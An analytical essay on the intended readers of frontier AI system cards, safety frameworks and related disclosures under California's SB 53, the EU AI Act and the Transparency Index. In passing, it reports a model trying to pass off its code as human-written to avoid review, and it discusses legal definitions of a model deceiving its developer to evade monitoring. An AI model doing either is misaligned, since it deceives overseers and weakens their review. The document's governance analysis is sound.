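# Who frontier AI system cards are written for

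## What are these documents, and who were they first meant for?

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes when it releases a new model. It describes what the model can do, how staff and outside testers checked it for dangers, what safeguards are in place, and why the company decided to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, routinely publish these cards. System cards developed from model cards, a much shorter kind of document that a group of researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2018.

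A regulator may read such a document to learn whether the company kept its promises, and a business may read it to learn whether the model will work in its product. Researchers look for methods they can check, while members of the public may only want to know whether the model is safe. A company that writes for one of these groups can easily leave out what another needs. The intended reader of a document is the group its writers meant to inform, whether they name that group or only imply it.

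### Four documents and how they fit together

A model card is usually a brief description of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards around the model and the decision to deploy it. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks across its models. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the combined risk from all of a company's current models.

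Companies use the labels "system card" and "model card" loosely, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. The research group tairc points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 covered a system of several models with a router choosing between them, while Anthropic uses "system card" for a document on a model's capabilities, safety tests and release. Google often keeps the older name, "model card", for its documents, but Samadi (2026) found in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that they contain a good deal about system safety and deployment.

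In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has added blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 does not have those blocks and is for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains how system cards differ from Risk Reports. A Risk Report covers the whole set of models and mitigations, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment. Anthropic does not issue a new Risk Report with every model, but its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

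For novel biological weapons, the safety framework sets the risk threshold and the system card reports evidence on whether a model meets it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect a month after the release and kept the same test, says a model meets the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The system card describes an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It restricted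 Fable 5's biology capabilities and deferred a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to a forthcoming Risk Report. A reader therefore needs all three documents to follow the full argument.

The fifth document is a compliance framework. Anthropic uses "separate documents" to address legal requirements that go beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy or differ from it. Regulators therefore have their own documents, although a system card can also serve as the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires when a company deploys a frontier model.

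Safety frameworks are younger than either kind of card. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counted 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A year after publishing it, Anthropic wrote that it had wanted to offer an example for others drafting their own policies, so its intended readers included its competitors. Lawmakers became readers too, and according to GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

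### The model card and its seven readers

The model card began as a response to failures that people discovered too late. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with collaborators that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, observed that the documentation supplied with models, where there was any, did little to help users foresee such problems. They proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany each released model, covering its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data behind it, ethical considerations, and test results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups.

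They were unusually explicit about readers, and listed seven kinds, each with a task.

| Reader | What the card should help them do |
|---|---|
| Machine learning practitioners | Judge how well the model suits a planned use, and track its performance over time |
| Model developers | Compare it with similar models and make decisions about training their own |
| Software developers | Design products that use the model's predictions |
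| Policymakers | Understand how a system may fail or succeed in ways that affect people |
| Organizations | Decide whether to adopt the technology |
| People with some machine learning knowledge | Learn the options for fine-tuning the model, combining it with others or adding rules |
| People whom the model affects | Understand how it works, and use the card to pursue remedies |

Elsewhere, the paper adds regulators, who could use a card to work out what to ask about a model. Still, five of the seven groups build with models or choose them, and the sample cards suit that audience. One covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, which means that many of the older men it labels as smiling are not. A developer can respond by adding images of older men to the training data or by keeping the program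 for low-stakes uses, such as finding cheerful moments in an album.

Mitchell and colleagues also allowed companies to withhold proprietary training techniques and private information, and they acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards. In their scheme, the card comes after a careful review has found that the benefits of release outweigh the risks, whereas the modern system card contains the case for release.

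### From Instagram's feed to GPT-4

Meta brought the term "system card" into wide use in February 2022, but its prototype was quite unlike the documents that now carry the name. It explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that model cards give an incomplete picture because the same model can do different jobs. An image classifier might flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. The company hoped that both "experts and nonexperts" would understand the card. The accompanying paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, used the vaguer term "stakeholders". In June 2023 Meta (2023) published 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram in 22 languages, and few AI documents before or since have been so clearly meant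 for lay readers.

In April 2022, OpenAI began showing DALL·E 2, an image generator, to what its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) called "a limited number of trusted users". The copy of the preview's card in the AI Incident Database is introduced as a summary of initial findings on potential risks and the measures against them. Some of the card went well beyond what those users needed. For example, OpenAI warned that merely demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it. That warning is of little use to someone trying out an image generator, but a journalist quoted it in a press report that the database also holds.

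In March 2023, with GPT-4, the card became a safety document for a general-purpose language model. OpenAI did not name the intended readers, but it wrote in the *GPT-4 System Card* that it focused on safety problems to "motivate further work in safety measurement, mitigation, and assurance". That is a goal for researchers, and the contents fit it. More than 50 outside experts probed the model on subjects from chemistry to cybersecurity, and the Alignment Research Center ran a preliminary test of whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Much of the card concerns an early version with few safeguards, which OpenAI used to show the underlying risks. Customers choosing a product had little reason to care about this version, because OpenAI was not offering it to them.

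Anthropic adopted the term "system card" later. Its developer documentation lists a "model card" for Claude 3 and a "system card" for Claude 3.7. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced the Claude 4 card as an account of safety tests conducted in line with its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the card also served as evidence that the company had kept a promise. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published three months later, includes a rare statement of purpose. In a single sentence, the company offers the document "for transparency and informational purposes", adds that the information might be relevant to users' understanding of the model, and warns that the card does not expand what users may do with the model. The sentence reads like legal drafting and could apply to almost any reader.

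The card of June 2026 runs to 319 pages, and neither its summary nor its introduction specifies its intended readers. Its contents suit several different groups. Instructions on how blocked requests behave in the programming interface matter to downstream providers, the businesses that build their own products on the model. A single line identifies Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area, a detail for regulators and lawyers. Roughly 55 pages of capability scores would help buyers compare products. The largest share, nearly 120 pages, goes to the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model deceives, cheats or acts recklessly, and includes measurements taken from inside the model. Few non-specialists could evaluate it. By page count alone, the card looks like a research document with added material for other readers.

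### Why the named reader may not be the real one

A system card's length and stated audience can both mislead about who it was written for. Meta addressed its cards to everyday users, but Popular Science reported in *Meta's New 'System Cards' Make Instagram's AI Algorithm a Little Less Mysterious* (2022) that the first one came after months of regulatory attention, and Gizmodo noted that the 2023 set followed years of criticism from researchers and advocates. A company can explain its feed to users in good faith and also want officials to notice.

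A model card may also inform many people who never open it, because its direct readers share its contents. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) studied practitioners using a clickable model card and found that nearly all of them, without prompting, described how they would use it to share information with others inside or outside their organisation. One thought it perfect for managers and the data science team but wanted a simplified version for outsiders. Anthropic now produces a shorter version itself, summarising each model's assessments on its Transparency Hub for quick access (Anthropic, 2026).

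A single document may have to serve every kind of reader. Samadi lists users looking for limits, policymakers looking for claims they can assess, journalists who need something to cite, business customers who want assurance, and the company's own staff, who need the public account to be consistent. Amazon's cloud division had an easier job because it was writing for one audience, its paying customers. When AWS (2022) launched its "AI Service Cards", it presented them as the transparency "that customers are asking for".

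### Four kinds of evidence

To work out whom a system card is for, we can start with what the company writes about its purpose. This is good evidence of how the company wants the card to be understood, and occasionally, as with GPT-4, the contents support it. But a statement of purpose is easy to write, and it doesn't establish who reads the card or whose needs shaped it.

Legal duties are stronger evidence of who the cards are written for. If a statute or an agreed code, such as SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice, entitles someone to certain information, the company has to write for at least that reader. But the duty does not show that the regulator studies what it receives, or explain the pages that no law requires. It also cannot explain the early cards, since OpenAI published the GPT-4 card two years before California passed SB 53.

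A card's contents and omissions are better evidence of which readers could use it. Retry instructions help programmers, and detailed test methods help researchers. Omissions are much harder to interpret. A company may leave out a result because it would help attackers, a concern Meta raised in 2022, because it would help competitors, or because nobody ran the test. Outside readers can't tell these reasons apart unless the company marks the gap, so tairc argues that companies should state what category of information is missing and who may see it. Neglect is also common. In a study of more than 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, which tairc cites, the evaluation and limitations sections were among those that developers filled in least often.

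The last kind of evidence is whose complaints get a document changed. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its Responsible Scaling Policy after "readers noted" unclear language. The policy had described a threshold at which AI would compress two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic specified the former. An edit like this shows that somebody read closely and that the company listened, which a statement of purpose cannot show. But Anthropic did not identify the readers, and by its own account neither of the two clarifications it made significantly changed the policy's substance. A change the company made against its own interests would be stronger evidence of influence. A changelog, the dated list of changes inside a document, also doesn't record complaints that led to no edit, so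 this method misses readers whom the company heard and turned down.

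## What must companies tell the public, and what only the regulator?

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to disclose what they know about severe risks, and specify who receives each disclosure. The public mostly gets policies and summaries. Officials get incident reports, assessments of models that a company uses in-house and, in Europe, a full risk assessment of each major model. A system card is one of the public disclosures, though officials can read it too.

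### California's duties, one by one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators wrote in its findings that mandatory reporting should provide "the government and the public" with timely and accurate information, so they had at least two readers in mind. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

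Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Political bias and poor answers to a suicidal teenager fall outside this definition.

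| Disclosure | Who owes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time the model is deployed |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large frontier developers | The public, in the transparency report | By the time the model is deployed |
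| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

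One section of the act, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, sets out the duties to publish. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets its risk thresholds, secures unreleased models against theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could therefore set a very high threshold for danger and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

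The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card or model card.

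The duty to report begins when a company deploys a model, which under the act means making it available to a third party for use. This includes a release to a few vetted partners, but not giving the model to an outside tester or using it only inside the company.

Companies may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act does not require them to show it to anyone. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

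Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A company must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also file reports, but they can't use the state's public records law to read companies' reports. From January 2027, the agency must report anonymised totals to the legislature and the governor each year.

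The ban on false statements applies regardless of who receives them. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. The wording is broad enough to cover a system card, a blog post or an interview, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Inflated coding scores would not normally violate it, because they are not statements about catastrophic risk.

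Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish the required basic report faces no fine under that clause.

### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the public more information. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), dated 26 August, outlines the bill as it then stood, including a provision headed "Internal use assessment publication". The Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, according to the legislative record in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). The committee's analysis of 11 September records that the bill no longer required companies to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Instead, companies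 would send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential. The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change among several amendments made "to address opposition concerns", and the bill's opponents were mostly business and technology groups. The act itself gives a different reason, that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Both reasons may be sincere, but the act already lets companies redact published documents to protect public safety, so the safety concern alone does not explain why the whole category became confidential. A better argument for confidentiality is that an honest account of how a model might escape a company's controls would have to describe those controls, and redacting that description could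 leave little worth reading.

The committee's analysis suggests that the public lost something important. It calls the summaries "particularly important" because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, whereas transparency reports cover only released models. Californians can now read a company's policy on internal use, but they have no right to see what the company found when it applied the policy.

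Some companies disclose part of this anyway. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic chose to describe mistakes that Claude Mythos 5 made while working for the company's own staff. In one case, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Another developer could leave a similar episode out of its card.

In the same round of negotiations, legislators further weakened outside scrutiny by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's central idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 provides more trust than verification, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services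 and the Attorney General no power to test a model and no right to see the full assessment behind a summary.

Ziosi and the other writers accept that much remains unsettled, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident reports. They call the law "a critical first step" and want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic and had co-led the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement.

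### What Europe's regulator gets

The EU's AI Act requires different documents for different readers. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that release a new general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The documentation covers matters companies rarely publish in full, such as design choices, training methods, computing resources and energy use. For models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, it also covers evaluation results and adversarial testing.

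Downstream providers get more practical information, including acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the technical means needed to integrate the model. This information must help them understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. The public is entitled to a summary of the content used for training.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a form that marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The form has no column for the public, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information. If a downstream provider asks for information beyond what is in the form, the company should normally respond within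 14 days.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and the AI Office is clearly the main reader of the documents it requires. A company must give the office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The company must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. In the Model Report, the company must justify its decision to release the model and document its risk assessment. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Companies must also report serious incidents to the office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

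Measure 10.2 of the chapter requires companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and sets no deadline in days. The company may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it must describe the results of the risk assessment and its mitigations at a high level. It doesn't have to publish a summary if the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

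Californians therefore have a firmer right than Europeans to a public document at release, but European officials have the right to a much fuller one. A company operating in both places can use one system card to meet the Californian duty and, when the Code calls for one, as the European public summary. The Model Report for European officials would still be a separate document.

The summary of training content is one indication of how well the European duty to the public works. AIAL's *Claude Opus 4.5*, an evaluation by researchers who look for and grade these summaries, reports that they could not find one for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. They may have missed it, but a public summary that specialists can't find is of little use to anyone else. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the later Claude Opus 5, is dated 23 July 2026, ten days before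 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 101, those fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The timing is consistent with the threat of fines having prompted the summary, but two models are too few to show that it did.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days, but under both laws, policies go to the public and incident reports go to the state.

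The federal government gets access to the models themselves. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June, three days after the date on Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July.

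The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how the AI testing framework works. Outsiders therefore can't tell what documents companies hand over along with a model, or whether officials learn anything that the system card leaves out. The public knows less about this arrangement than about any other described here, though it may have the most influence on whether a model reaches the market.

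### Which lines did the law add?

Anthropic's June 2026 card shows how the Californian duties appear in a system card. The table below compares it with the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic published in August 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53.

| Item in SB 53 | June 2026 card | August 2025 addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | On the cover | On the cover |
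| Way to contact the developer | Link to a Support page | None in the introduction |
| Release date | Full date on the cover | Month and year on the cover |
| Supported languages | Described as "multilingual", with no list | None in the introduction |
| Types of output | Text only | None in the introduction |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable 5; defending critical software for Mythos 5 | None listed |
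| Restrictions on use | Usage Policy, plus blocks on some high-risk requests | Usage Policy |

The contact link, the note on languages and the statement about output appear in the later card but not in the introduction to the earlier one. All three are very brief. On languages, Anthropic writes only that Claude usually replies in the user's language and that quality varies. A business that wants to know how well the model handles a particular language must turn to the test results, nearly 290 pages later. The note on languages arguably meets a legal requirement, but it would not help many customers.

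One weakness of this comparison is that the addendum is a short supplement to the Claude 4 card of May 2025, so Anthropic may have seen no need to repeat basic facts in it. Anthropic's other cards suggest that it adjusted its template over several months, rather than rewriting it for 1 January, when SB 53 took effect. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, still has only a month and year on its cover. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still lists a section called "Usage policy" on its contents page. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had renamed that section "Usage Policy and support". A contact link could have sat under the old heading, so the new name is only weak evidence of when the link arrived.

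The June card names Anthropic Ireland, Limited, although California's SB 53 does not require companies to identify a model's European provider. The EU requires a training summary for Claude Opus 5, and its first field lists the same company. The summary also directs readers, including European officials, to Anthropic's system cards, which are voluntary.

SB 53 requires only summaries for its four extra duties on large developers, but Anthropic writes much more. The June card has 42 pages on the risks covered by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and another 12 on cybersecurity, including tests by the non-profit evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

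### Why Anthropic keeps two frameworks

Anthropic already had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, when SB 53 passed. Rather than try to use it to comply with the law, the company published a second one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the new document would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice.

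The two documents cover different dangers. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key fields. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, but the EU's Code lists it among the systemic risks that companies must assess. Anthropic's December announcement did not mention manipulation, but the Transparency Hub did by July 2026. The compliance framework's intended readers therefore probably include officials in Brussels as well as California.

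SB 53 suggests another reason for keeping the documents apart, though Anthropic does not give it. Under the statute, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If the Responsible Scaling Policy were that framework, every promise in it could become enforceable, and Anthropic would have to justify each material change within 30 days. With separate documents, Anthropic can make ambitious promises in the policy without making them enforceable as part of the framework. This could be good for the public, because a company that risks a fine for missing ambitious goals may stop setting them. But it also means that the state cannot hold Anthropic to the policy it is best known for. In either document, Anthropic is still prohibited from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

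Anthropic may not be alone in this. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares Anthropic's policy with two OpenAI documents, the Preparedness Framework and a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

Anthropic wrote in a statement on the EU's Code that the Safety and Security Frameworks the Code requires build on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, Anthropic's first framework, therefore helped shape the rules that apply to its second.

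### Have system cards become compliance filings?

There is a reasonable case that they have. Several lines in the June card are hard to explain without a statute, and Anthropic refers to its compliance framework throughout the risk sections. It describes outside testing as part of that framework and says the results inform decisions about its "systemic risk areas", a phrase from European law. The ban on misleading statements also gives lawyers a reason to check every sentence about catastrophic risk, including the many that no law requires the company to write.

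However, SB 53 does not require the card's sections on everyday safeguards, model welfare and capabilities, which take up about a third of its pages. No regulator asks for the 34 pages on model welfare, which examine whether the model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The EU's AI Office can ask for evaluation results, but this does not oblige Anthropic to publish dozens of benchmark scores. The company also reported, without being required to, that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm.

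The order of events also supports this, since long cards came before the law. Anthropic argued that the act makes existing practices mandatory, so that companies can't quietly abandon them as models improve or competition grows. On this view, the law set a minimum for system cards that already existed.

That minimum protects some readers much better than others. Someone worried about bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control has a legal right to a summary of the company's assessment. A parent, a teacher or a business customer depends largely on what the company chooses to include. Under SB 53, Anthropic could drop the child safety results from its next card but not the summary of its bioweapons assessment.

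## Do companies that sell to businesses disclose more?

Companies that sell to businesses disclose more on average, but three companies account for most of the difference. The extra disclosure is mainly about how they built their models rather than how risky the models are. Business customers have leverage that the public lacks. A bank choosing between models can ask each developer for information and take its money elsewhere if the developer provides none. If that pressure works, developers that depend on business customers should publish more than those that depend on consumers.

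### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The best data on this come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include both frontier models and much cheaper ones. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point by publishing a specific piece of information about its flagship model. Of these indicators, 34 cover "upstream" inputs such as training data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage policies and monitoring.

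For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven (30%) agreed, including Google, OpenAI and IBM, down from 74% in 2024. For six more companies, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information themselves, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest the results, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

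That average was 41 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop is partly due to changes in the indicators and in the companies scored. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and revised 36, making several of them stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Some companies did disclose less, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, likewise stopped giving the size of its training data.

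Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so high scores may partly reflect memorized answers. Only four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM's risk tests were reproducible. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell a model, whereas reported risks could invite lawsuits from customers the model harms.

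### A large gap that rests on three companies

Wan and colleagues also sorted the companies by business model. They counted a company as business-focused if it offers a programming interface but no app on Google Play, consumer-focused if it offers only an app, and hybrid if it offers both. The table also shows whether anyone can download each company's flagship model ("open weights") and who prepared the report that the researchers scored.

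| Company | Score | Business model | Open weights | Report by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Business | Yes | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Business | No | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Business | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Hybrid | No | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Hybrid | No | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Business | No | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Hybrid | No | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Hybrid | Yes | Researchers |
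| Meta | 31 | Consumer | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Hybrid | Yes | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Hybrid | No | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumer | No | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Hybrid | No | Researchers |

(The paper elsewhere lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only 46 and 31 fit its published mean.)

The four business-focused companies average 68 points, the seven hybrids 30 and the two consumer companies 22.5. The gap is widest upstream, where business-focused companies earned around five times as many points as the rest, as Stanford CRFM notes. IBM earned every upstream point and published what its model cost to build, about $10 million.

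Amazon doesn't fit the pattern. It earned 17% of the points for explaining how it acquired training data, none for describing the data's properties and 11% for disclosing computing power. Google, a hybrid, did at least as well on all three. Amazon also acknowledged withholding information on 33 of the 100 indicators, more than Google or Anthropic did. Amazon's cloud division had been publishing cards for paying customers since 2022, so a company can write for its customers and still score poorly.

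The business-focused companies also have a much smaller lead on risks and safeguards, the subjects that fill a system card. On risks, IBM earned full marks, but Anthropic and OpenAI tied with AI21 Labs at 60%, ahead of Amazon and Writer at 40%. On safeguards built into the model, Anthropic and OpenAI matched IBM at 80% and beat the other three. All four business-focused companies, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned full marks for safeguards that matter to deployers, such as protections that outside developers can add to their own products.

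The classification is crude. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses, but it counts as a hybrid because it also has an app. Classifying companies by share of revenue might have put it in the business group, which would have lowered that group's average.

### Are customers the cause?

Wan and colleagues offer customer demand as one explanation. A business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want assurances about the training data and safety tests before it signs a contract. Consumers have less use for such details. IBM's advertising supports this explanation, since it contrasts the company's Granite models with others "trained on pirated data", which suggests IBM thinks some buyers care about the source of the data.

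Earlier editions of the Index count against this explanation. In 2023 Amazon scored 12 and AI21 Labs 25, both well below average, while Meta and OpenAI were among the leaders. Amazon was already selling to businesses through its cloud division. If business customers had been pushing companies to disclose, Amazon should not have scored so low.

In 2023 the researchers compiled all the reports themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to write their own. About half the points that AI21 Labs and Writer earned that year were for information they had never published before. They seem to have disclosed it because the researchers asked, rather than because a customer did. Even IBM's record score in 2025 owes something to the scorers, because almost every IBM answer copies the format of the examples they supplied. The immediate readers of the most transparent report in the Index were therefore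 the people grading it, although IBM may have hoped that a top score would impress customers.

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports in 2025, which helped their scores. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, against 25 for those that left the reports to the researchers. But this can't explain the whole gap between business-focused companies and the others. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, the four business-focused ones averaged 68 and the other three 36. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with. On six indicators based on public information, such as published terms of use, the companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the rest.

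Open weights are a weak explanation for the scores. IBM and AI21 Labs release theirs, but Writer does not, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release theirs while scoring in the bottom half. Company size is an even weaker explanation. The paper gives averages of 46 for established firms and 36 for startups, but it lists xAI as established, and the 46 is correct only if xAI is counted as a startup. If xAI is counted as established, both groups average about 41.

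A stronger rival explanation is that the top three have fewer secrets to protect. Writer spent $7–8 million on its model, a small sum by frontier standards. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained an earlier model with 6 × 10^23 computing operations, about 1/170 of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models probably took the most computing power disclosed the least about it. Google told them that exact figures could help competitors work out its methods. A company that isn't competing at the frontier can publish the same figures with little risk, and this explains the upstream gap at least as well as customer demand does.

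Copyright lawsuits may discourage some sellers from disclosing their data sources while making disclosure more valuable to others. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case, and a company facing such claims has good reason not to list its sources. But the same lawsuits give buyers a reason to ask about data, so IBM can advertise its disclosure.

The scoring rules may also favour business-focused companies. In 2025 the researchers began awarding points to a company that says it lacks some information and names the party that has it. IBM and Writer explained that their customers hold the data on how people use their models. IBM earned 80% of the points for usage data and Writer earned 100%, while the average was 25%.

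The sample includes only four business-focused companies, too few to separate these causes statistically. It also leaves out companies that refused to take part, one of which told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. The Index supports only the modest conclusion that selling to businesses can give a company a reason to disclose but does not force it to.

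### What a buyer needs from a card

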